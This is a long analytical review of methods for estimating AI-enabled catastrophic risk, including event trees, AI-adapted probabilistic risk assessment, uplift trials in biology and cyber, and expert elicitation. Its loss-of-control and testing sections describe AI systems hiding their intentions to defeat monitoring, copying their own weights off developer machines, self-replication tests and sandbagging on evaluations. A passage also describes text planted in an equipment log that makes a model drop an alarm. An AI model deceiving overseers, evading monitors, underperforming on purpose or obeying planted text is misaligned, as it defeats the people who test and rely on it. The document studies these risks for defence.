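The US Department of Homeland Security faced this problem in its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006. The department used an event tree with 17 steps, from a terrorist group's decision to attack, through its choice of target and pathogen, to production, transport and release. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices in much the same form as for the technical steps, and the department then ranked 28 pathogens by the resulting risk.

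A National Academies committee reviewed the work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and advised the department not to use the assessment in its existing form. Its central objection was that terrorists choose their next step after seeing what defenders have done. Suppose the government stockpiles a vaccine against one pathogen. If the tree has a fixed probability that terrorists choose that pathogen, the vaccine appears to remove a large part of the risk. But real terrorists might switch to another pathogen, and the vaccine would then reduce the risk by much less. The committee wanted analysts to model attackers as decision-makers who pick the option that best serves their aims, so that the model would recalculate the probability of each choice whenever the defences changed.

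Barry Ezell and colleagues defended event trees in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They argued that to build a decision model, an analyst needs to know what the attackers want, what they know about the defences and how carefully they plan, and a government may know little about any of these. They added that experts can account for adaptation if the analyst asks them again after each change in the defences. This argument is fair for estimating today's risk, but weaker when officials want to compare many possible defences, because the experts would have to reconsider the attackers' choices for each one.

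In the electricity example, the attackers choose whom to attack, how often to try and which way in to use. If the operator strengthens its staff logins, they may enter through a supplier or attack a neighbouring operator instead. The first operator's tree would then show a fall in risk that had not occurred across the wider region. Once the attackers are inside a network, the technical steps depend more on skill and equipment than on these choices, so an ordinary event tree describes them reasonably well. A sensible compromise is to model the choices of target and method as decisions and use a tree for the rest. The tree is still an approximation, because staff and attackers react to each other during the attack.

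Most current models of AI risk have the same weakness as the 2006 assessment. Jackson and colleagues describe them as snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed set of defences. Analysts could add the reactions of both sides, or simulate many attackers and defenders who respond to each other, but with each addition they would have to estimate more quantities from the same thin evidence. The alternative is to keep the model simple and rebuild it often. Workshop participants doubted that the field had enough people to keep up with the rebuilding.

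### A version for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is the most detailed attempt to adapt the reactor engineers' approach. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) covers methods that break an accident into events, give each a probability and combine the probabilities. Nobody can break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as reactor engineers do with a plant, and developers keep changing the network through further training. Wisakanto and her colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

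The assessor begins with the properties of the AI system, called aspects, which fall into four groups. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about, such as software flaws or biology. Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet. Impact domains are the parts of the world that could be harmed, such as public infrastructure. For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that aspect reached the highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. The assessor then looks at combinations, since knowledge of software flaws is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network.

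For each aspect, the assessor considers harm from competence and harm from incompetence. A competent model might help an attacker reach the operator's control equipment. An incompetent model that the operator had installed to help its engineers might misread an alarm and recommend shutting down the wrong line. The four-step attack tree would miss the second route because it involves no attacker, which is a good reason to make a systematic list, even a rough one.

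The assessor next traces pathways forward from an aspect of the system, such as knowledge of software flaws, to what it could lead to, and backward from a harm, such as a long power cut, to what would have to come before it. A route that appears in only one direction may mean the other analysis has a gap.

The assessor then assigns each scenario a severity band and a likelihood band. The six severity bands run from marginal to globally catastrophic, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental harm. The likelihood bands are ranges of odds. Bands are a reasonable choice when experts can barely agree on the nearest power of ten, but they are coarse enough that a safeguard could halve a risk without moving it to a different band.

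A log records the assumptions behind each estimate, the quality of the evidence, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. This addresses the complaint that nobody could follow the calculations in the Reactor Safety Study. When team members disagree, they examine one another's reasoning and then select the highest reasonable estimates to avoid understating a risk. That rule is defensible for safety, but it makes the final report card more cautious than a best estimate, so it is not directly comparable with ordinary estimates for floods or pandemics.

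Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth over depth, and would accept "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one. In 2025 their tool was an early spreadsheet version in its first user tests, so it has a far shorter track record than the reactor methods. The difficulty with neural networks may matter less for misuse than Wisakanto and colleagues suggest. In the attack on the electricity operator, the analyst has to break down the attack rather than the model. The model changes the probabilities at some steps, and people understand most of the other steps.

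Failure mode and effects analysis starts with the parts of a system. Engineers ask how each part could fail and what would follow. The method works well for equipment, such as the operator's backup power supplies, but it can miss harms that arise when several parts interact, and it is of little use inside a neural network.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For every command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller didn't give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. Suppose a grid operator lets an AI agent reroute electricity while an engineer watches a screen. Every component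 might work as designed, and the engineer might still approve a dangerous change because the screen updates a minute late. A fault tree of component failures could easily miss this. STPA does not produce probabilities, so it can add scenarios to a risk estimate but cannot replace one.

### Routes that nobody listed

The main objection to this mapping is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might cause harm. Reactor engineers faced a milder form of the objection. Lewis and colleagues accepted that a complete set of trees is "conceptually impossible", and asked instead whether the missing sequences added enough risk to matter, which they defined as at least doubling the total. Nobody had shown that a new sequence would do that in the three years since the study appeared, but some of the group still had "a nagging uncertainty". One member, the physicist Frank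 von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be confident that the known and unknown sequences together were as rare as the study claimed.

Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove their list complete, but they were confident in it because they knew the physical processes that could melt the fuel. However an accident began, it could release a large amount of radioactivity only if the fuel melted.

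The routes to some AI harms also pass through the same few points. Attackers may find thousands of ways to use a model, but to black out a region they have to interfere with a limited set of equipment, or with the people and fuel supplies that keep it running. An analyst who works backward from the blackout is therefore more likely to cover the important routes than one who works forward from everything the model can do. However, each map covers only one harm, so a government would need many maps and could still overlook a kind of harm altogether.

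The usual reply to the objection is that a partial map still gives a lower bound. In symbols,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm by a listed route}) + P(\text{harm only by unlisted routes})$$

The second term cannot be negative, so the true risk is at least as large as the risk from the listed routes. But analysts don't know the first term exactly, and if they overestimate it by more than the missing routes would add, their "lower bound" will be higher than the true risk. The Reactor Safety Study had errors in both directions, and an assessment that selects the highest reasonable estimates is biased upward by design. To obtain a real lower bound, analysts would have to deliberately choose low values for the listed routes.

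An incomplete list of routes does not necessarily give a lower bound on added risk. Analysts can also overlook ways in which AI prevents harm, which could make the added risk look larger than it is. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds useful for comparing safeguards and finding the dominant routes, but a comparison can be wrong if a safeguard pushes attackers onto a route that nobody listed.

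Lewis and colleagues advised the NRC to map accident sequences even where data were thin, and to state the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify" what could only be roughly bounded. They also wanted analysts to study new warning events as they appeared. For AI, an agency could check each serious incident against its existing maps. If most incidents followed routes already on the maps, the maps would deserve more trust, but only for the kinds of harm that had occurred.

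### Loss of control

Loss of control is the hardest of the main AI risks to map. Analysts of cyberattacks can start from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps that real attackers take, maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent exists for loss of control, and that there are no past catastrophes to build one from. Analysts also don't share a clear endpoint. An AI agent that ignores a stop instruction for ten minutes and a system that permanently takes over critical infrastructure could both count as loss of control.

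The barriers are also harder to treat as separate branches in a loss-of-control scenario than in a misuse scenario, where a person adapts to the defences and uses the model as a tool. When control is lost, the AI system itself might look for ways around its restrictions. One ability, such as hiding its intentions, could defeat testing, monitoring and human review together, which would be a common cause failure across nearly the whole tree. The analyst would also need to know how likely the system is to act against its operators, which depends on the neural network's internal workings.

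More narrowly defined harms are easier to map. Suppose the harm is that an AI agent copies its own weights from a developer's computers to an outside machine. The agent would need access to the weights, a connection that could carry a very large file, and a powerful enough computer at the other end. The developer's staff would also have to miss the transfer or fail to stop it. Each of these conditions can go into an ordinary fault tree, and a developer can test most of them. Mapping what the copied system would do next and how people would respond is much harder.

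## Testing what a model can do and how much it helps people

An analyst can use a map of an attack to see which probabilities to look for, and testers can measure some of the factors that determine them. The cheapest method is to ask an AI model questions. Having the model carry out a task in an imitation of the real setting is more realistic but more expensive. The most expensive method is to measure what people achieve with and without the model's help.

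### Question sets

A question set is an exam with an answer key. Software can mark it in minutes, so testers can run it on every new model and compare the scores.

Some exams require very little of a model. WMDP-Chem is a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous chemical knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which the software shows the model a question with four options, A to D, and checks which letter the model rates as the most probable next word, without having it write an answer. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so a score of 40 percent suggests that the model can identify about 20 percent of the answers and guesses the rest.

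The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, uses open-ended questions, whose answers are harder to guess. Its private question sets in biology and chemistry each contain more than 280 questions. Specialists, most of them with doctorates, scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best models scored about 60 percent higher than the specialists in biology.

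DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre, tests people as well as models. FedScoop reported that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that Scale kept the questions private so developers couldn't train models on them. In *Introducing DualChem*, Sehwag (2026) reports that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent on their own and about 48 percent with a model's help. This is evidence of uplift, but only in answering questions and only for people who already knew some chemistry. Even with help, they did no better than the average model did alone, which was about half the questions right, so people may not get the full benefit of a model's ability when they use it.

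Scale also had the models judge how risky each question was. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers did not see models refuse more often when they rated the risk as high and the benefit as low. The models' severity ratings agreed only weakly with those of human experts. An analyst drawing an event tree therefore shouldn't count a model's ability to recognise a dangerous question as a barrier to misuse.

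The models should not necessarily have refused most of the questions, because Scale chose ones that a chemist with a legitimate purpose might well ask. A model that refused them all would be useless to that chemist. The analyst needs to know how often somebody with a harmful purpose would get a useful answer, which depends partly on how hard the safeguards are to get around. When AISI compared two models released six months apart, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one as of the other for some kinds of malicious request. But they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

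### Simulated tasks

An attacker has to take many steps in the right order and recover from mistakes. Question sets can't show whether a model could do that, so testers also give models tools and a goal. The simplest tests of this kind in cybersecurity are "capture the flag" exercises. The testers hide a string of text in a computer system with a flaw, and the model passes if it finds the string.

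A cyber range is a closed network of simulated office computers and servers, sometimes with industrial equipment attached. The testers supply the model, software for issuing commands, a starting point in the network and a limit on time or computing power. They then score how far the model gets. AISI uses these larger tests as well as shorter exercises.

For the electricity operator, testers could connect a copy of its office network to a copy of its control equipment. If a model got from one to the other in, say, six of ten attempts, that would be useful evidence about the "spread" step of the event tree. It would not give the probability of that step, because the real network has different flaws and its staff might notice the intruder. The test would also make an attack look too easy if it had no defenders, or too hard if it gave the model poor tools.

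AISI's published results show rapid progress in cyber tasks. In early 2024, models completed just over 10 percent of its apprentice-level tasks on average, and by late 2025 they completed about half. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could finish expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. Measured by the time a human expert would need, models went from tasks of under ten minutes in early 2023 to tasks of over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimates that this length doubled roughly every eight months. It treats that doubling time as an upper bound, so the true pace may have been faster. These figures stop more than a year ago, and an agency that used them in a risk estimate now would probably underestimate what attackers can do. Governments also run classified cyber tests.

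The same approach can be used to test for some of the conditions for losing control of an AI system. AISI tests models on simplified versions of the steps an AI system would need to take to copy itself to other computers. Success rates rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. These results are evidence only of ability, since AISI had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted.

Lawrence Livermore tests for another danger, that an outsider might manipulate a model the energy industry relies on. The laboratory built its Mjölnir AI Testbed with the Department of Energy's office for energy-sector cybersecurity, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Utilities, equipment vendors and researchers upload a model and run attacks on it. The platform scores how easily the attacks manipulate the model or make it leak information, so users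 can compare models on the same attacks.

Suppose the electricity operator wants a model to summarise alarms for its engineers. An attacker might plant text in an equipment log that makes the model leave out an important alarm. Testing two models on Mjölnir could help the operator choose the more resistant one, and that choice doesn't require an estimate of the total risk. To estimate the risk, the analyst would also have to know how often anyone would try this and whether the engineers would see the alarm anyway. FedScoop's account of the launch includes no scores.

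### Trials with people

A randomised trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI model, so the two groups should differ in skill and motivation only by chance. If their results differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the model is probably the cause.

Early trials on biological risks mostly involved written plans. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants and a RAND exercise with teams of planners, neither of which found a statistically significant benefit from the models of the time. AISI later had people without a scientific background write laboratory protocols. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

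Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the success rate by a smaller factor. For example, if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54 percent, or 2.7 times the original. An analyst who multiplied the success probability in an event tree by 4.7 would overstate the effect considerably.

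Having a written plan also doesn't mean that someone can complete the experiment. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced that it would work with OpenAI to measure how much a model helps people in a real laboratory. Experts would carry out safe, standard procedures with help from GPT-4o, which could handle images and speech as well as text.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) described a study with non-expert volunteers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported the results that December, from a pilot with ten people who worked at Los Alamos and had no laboratory experience. The researchers had dropped the version with video and speech because volunteers found it distracting. That version also kept telling them to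 press a red button that the equipment did not have. In the final study, five people used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone.

Participants had to complete a routine three-day procedure in genetic engineering. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, as did one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and a final chemical analysis confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. The first-attempt difference could easily have arisen by chance. If the model made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group 26 percent of the time. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, so the results are weak evidence of what an amateur could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues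 accept that the pilot was too small to establish an effect and regard their observations of how people used the model as equally important.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests.

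The participants had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that used safe stand-ins and together resembled the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using NIST's Randomness Beacon, a public stream of random numbers that makes tampering easy to detect. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of the three central tasks, before the trial began, so they couldn't switch to a more striking result afterward. These precautions are reassuring because the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, partly funded the trial.

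Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the central tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or making success more than two and a half times as likely. It is accurate to report this result as "no significant difference", but it would be a mistake to report it as "no uplift".

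Other measures suggest a modest benefit. About 69 percent of the AI group learned to grow cells reliably, against 55 percent of the internet group, and those with AI learned about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed 21 of those steps. A statistical model combining the results of all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. Still, the upper end of the range counts against claims that the models of mid-2025 made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks.

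AI appears to help novices much more with tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks that required no laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI may help less in the laboratory because the work there depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing or watching. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

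Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause. They and their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, for example about which materials to use. The newer models they tested in 2026 did better. If novices failed mainly for lack of practical skill, better models might change little, but if they failed because of bad advice, the 2025 result is already out of date. Both causes probably contributed, and only another trial could show how much the better advice helps people in the lab.

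### How many people a trial needs

A trial can miss a real effect if too few people take part. Suppose that 5 percent of novices complete some task without AI and 10 percent complete it with AI. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning that they would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. They also usually test at the 5 percent level, which means that if AI made no difference, they would wrongly report one only one time in 20. With success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\bar p$ as their average, each group needs about

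$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people. The number 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For $p_1 = 0.05$ and $p_2 = 0.10$, the top of the fraction is about 1.086 and the bottom is 0.0025, so each group needs about 435 people. A trial on the Active Site pattern, with 39 sessions of four hours, would then take up to 136,000 hours of participants' time in the laboratory.

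Detecting larger effects takes far fewer participants. A rise from 5 to 20 percent requires 76 people per group, about as many as Hong and colleagues had. They had planned for a rise from about 19 to 40 percent. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12 and 27 percent. They calculate that, at the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

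Rare successes are the main difficulty for an agency that studies catastrophes. If AI raised a novice's chance of completing a task from 0.5 to 1 percent, a trial would need nearly 4,700 people in each group to detect the difference. Yet that increase could matter a great deal if thousands of people were attempting the task.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift trials shouldn't aim for statistical significance. For a very persistent attacker, one with only a 1 percent chance of giving up after a failure, they suggest starting with about 100 people in the AI group, because researchers want to catch successes that happen about 1 percent of the time. However, a group of 100 has only a 63 percent chance of including even one such success, and researchers would need about 300 people to raise that chance to 95 percent. They are right that closely observing a few people can show how a model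 helps, which is often what a developer needs to know to design a safeguard. But an agency that wants a number for a risk estimate needs the larger trial.

Both teams recommend scoring progress through many small steps, which gives researchers more information from each participant. Researchers also need a task of the right difficulty, which is hard to judge in advance. The Los Alamos task was too easy, because most people eventually managed it without AI, while the central tasks at Active Site were so hard that almost everyone failed with or without AI.

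### What makes the results too high or too low

A model looks less capable than it is when testers prompt it badly, allow too few attempts or leave out useful tools. On a public test of software engineering in late 2024, AISI found that the best outside software for guiding a model and giving it tools raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent compared with a minimal setup. AISI acknowledges that its own tests may underestimate the most that models can do. People also vary in how well they use a model. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, although everyone had received four hours of training. More use may not help, however, since the heavier users did no better at growing cells.

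Safe stand-in tasks can bias a result in either direction. Hong and colleagues simplified some of the tasks and supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. A novice's success rate may therefore be higher in the trial than outside it. But if AI is especially helpful with the parts the researchers left out, such as planning and buying equipment, the trial would understate the uplift. Short tasks can also hide an effect that builds up over an attack. If AI made each of three steps in the attack on the electricity operator 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed, but a trial of one step would show only the 1.4-fold increase.

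Saturation occurs when models answer nearly all the questions in a set correctly, so the scores no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. In a common version, the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ correctly answers a question of difficulty $b$ is

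$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $a = 1$, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance, and one unit more ability raises this to 73 percent. For a model already three units above the difficulty, the same improvement raises the chance only from 95 to 98 percent. Ellison and colleagues, who work at RAND, found that many tasks in dual-use biology tests are no longer informative. The recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. An average over all the tasks would make that progress look smaller than it is.

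Models may also detect that they are being tested. They could then refuse requests they would grant to an ordinary user, or do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence that they did so unprompted. Testers can make a test look more like ordinary use, or check whether a little extra training on similar tasks produces a suspiciously large jump in the score. Trials with people may be less exposed to this problem because the model receives ordinary questions from someone actually trying to do the work.

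### Keeping up with new models

AI developers release models faster than researchers can finish trials. During the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to two new models: OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The result therefore reflects a changing mixture of models. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, six months after the last session.

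Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers can't run laboratory trials for every model release. They propose a few large trials, perhaps shared among several institutions, to find out where AI helps people and where it confuses them. Researchers would then turn those situations into automated tests for later models, such as a video of equipment with a question about how to operate it. The approach seems sensible for a national laboratory, which can provide the equipment and specialist staff. But an automated test would be useful only to the extent that its results match what people do, and that match could weaken as models and their users change. Researchers would have to repeat the large trial periodically to check.

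Comparing a new model with an older one can also save time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by two researchers at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, describes a pilot of this design. The researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight working hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The design suits a reviewer who wants to know what one release adds, but it could miss gains that build up slowly over many releases unless the researchers keep one old model, or a group without AI, as a fixed point of comparison.

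The results of the trials so far are hard to combine because the trials differ so much in size and statistical method. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published trials of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work. One has 153 participants and another has eight. Some use formal significance tests, some give only ratios or counts of passes and failures, and the trial with eight people reports no statistical method.

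NIST is taking comments on its draft guidance for evaluating uplift, Special Publication 2400-801, until 22 February 2027. To make trials comparable, such guidance would need to specify who counts as a novice, how much training participants get, what the comparison group may use and what counts as success. It would also need to require an uncertainty interval with every result, since "no significant uplift" alone can be consistent with anything from no effect to a large one.

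An agency also needs a rule for when to test with safeguards on or off, and the right choice depends on the scenario. Hong and colleagues' trial without filters is a reasonable guide to what people could do with a model that anyone can download and modify, or one that has been stolen. For a model available only through its developer's website, an agency would want a second trial with the filters on, in which some participants try to get around them.

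## Getting probabilities from experts

An analyst has to ask experts how many capable groups will attack an electricity operator next year, and how likely the operator's staff are to notice them. Trials and cyber ranges can't measure either, and there are too few past incidents to settle these questions. Jackson and colleagues think analysts rely on experts partly because tests don't measure what a risk estimate needs. They warn that relying on experts too much shifts the burden of uncertainty onto personal judgement.

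Casually asking people for probabilities produces poor estimates. They stay close to the first number they hear, defer to senior colleagues and give ranges that are too narrow. Structured expert elicitation is designed to limit these errors.

### How an elicitation works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (November 2024) divides the procedure into ten steps, which would suit the electricity example well.

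The organisers first write a precise question, such as "If a skilled criminal group controls one computer in the office network, what is the probability that it can send commands to the control equipment within 30 days?" A question like "Could attackers reach the control equipment?" is too vague, because each expert may imagine a different attacker. The organisers then choose panellists with different backgrounds, such as grid engineers and investigators of past intrusions, and check them for conflicts of interest. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants thought that people who understand both AI and a specialist field were especially scarce.

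All the experts get the same evidence and some training. They might practise on questions with known answers and discover that their "90 percent" ranges contain the truth only half the time. Each expert then gives a private estimate with reasons, the panel discusses the differences, and everyone can revise. The organisers then combine the estimates and document the reasoning. Independent reviewers follow the work as it happens.

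Procedures differ mainly in how they handle disagreement among experts. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the experts' answers, and the experts revise them in repeated rounds until the answers converge. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds usually take three to four months. Anonymity protects junior experts from pressure, but experts may also converge because they are tired of disagreeing. The commission's guidance asks organisers to represent the range of views in the technical community, which seems a better aim than convergence when there is little evidence.

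The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has two rounds of estimates. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Between rounds, the experts share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording without seeking consensus. The organisers then combine the second-round answers mathematically. Anderson-Samways and Delaney used IDEA in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* to estimate the probability that a government-led project would build the first AI of a defined, very advanced level, assuming the United States built it first, by 2035. Six professional forecasters gave an average of 28 percent, and five policy specialists gave an average of 40 percent. The average 90 percent range, 11 to 61 percent, is much more informative than the overall average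 of 34 percent alone.

### Cooke's classical model

The simplest way to combine estimates is to weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed weighting experts by how well they do on a test. In Cooke's classical model, the experts answer both the target questions and "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, the seed questions were about past changes in food prices and the target questions were about future ones.

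For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which the truth should fall below 5, 50 and 95 percent of the time. These values create four bins, with expected shares $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. If $s_k$ is the share of the $N$ true answers that actually fell into bin $k$, the calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. $C$ is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

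An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones with an information score:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the share of the overall range for question $i$ that bin $k$ covers. The overall range includes every expert's values and the true answer, plus a tenth more at each end. An expert's weight is then

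$$w \propto C \times I \ \text{ if } C \geq \alpha, \qquad w = 0 \ \text{ if } C < \alpha$$

The analyst tries different values of the cut-off $\alpha$, scores each resulting combined forecast on the seed questions as if it came from one more expert, and keeps the value with the best score.

Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions and the cut-off is 0.05. All the numbers are illustrative:

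| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration $C$ | Information $I$ | $C \times I$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 68% |
| B | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 32% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.0003 | 0 |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but the true value fell outside them ten times, when it should have about twice. Suppose the three experts give mean estimates of 10, 20 and 60 percent for the chance that attackers reach the control equipment. Equal weighting gives 30 percent, and Cooke's weights give about 13 percent. Because the frequency of the long power cut is calculated by multiplying the steps together, using Cooke's weights instead of equal ones would cut the final estimate by more than half.

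*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2007) reviewed the model's use with 45 expert panels. Its comparisons favoured the model over equal weighting, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they scored the methods with Cooke's own formula, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. A fairer test would use some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the methods.

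The calibration formula also treats the seed questions as independent. If one misunderstanding spoils five of an expert's answers, the formula counts five separate failures. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction. This matters because the weights depend on the size of the calibration scores, not just their order.

For AI, the biggest obstacle is finding good seed questions. A study of future food prices can ask experts about past prices, which are similar, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes to ask about. Unpublished trial results are probably the best substitute, at least for the steps that a trial can measure.

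### The expert panels for NUREG-1150

Sandia helped develop one of the first thorough procedures for expert elicitation as part of NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of severe accident risks at five American nuclear plants, published in final form in 1990. Expert panels considered the issues most likely to dominate the risk, and project staff considered some of the others. Lorenz and Fritz report that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

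The procedure drew on criticism from the Lewis group, which had reviewed the earlier Reactor Safety Study, and from a committee under Herbert Kouts, which reviewed a draft of NUREG-1150 in 1987. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) explains that the criticisms showed a need for explicit principles for collecting and using expert opinion. The project then chose experts with more diverse views, trained them to recognise common biases and documented their reasoning fully. It gave the experts equal weight, so disagreement among them widened the final distribution.

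*Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, which came partly from Sandia and Los Alamos, calls the elicitation process one of the study's major contributions and credits it with making possible a comprehensive uncertainty analysis, which the Reactor Safety Study had lacked. People involved in the work made that judgement, but the improvement answered a specific complaint. However, nobody could check most of the probabilities against real accidents. An AI agency also couldn't spend years on a panel when important new models appear every few months.

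### Estimates of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the largest elicitation on AI and biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The respondents estimated the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

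The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the specialists' median answers:

| Condition | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
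| The same, with strong safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

These conditional estimates help a government by showing which developments experts would find alarming and how much they expect a safeguard to reduce the risk. But the experts' timing can be wrong. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, and OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

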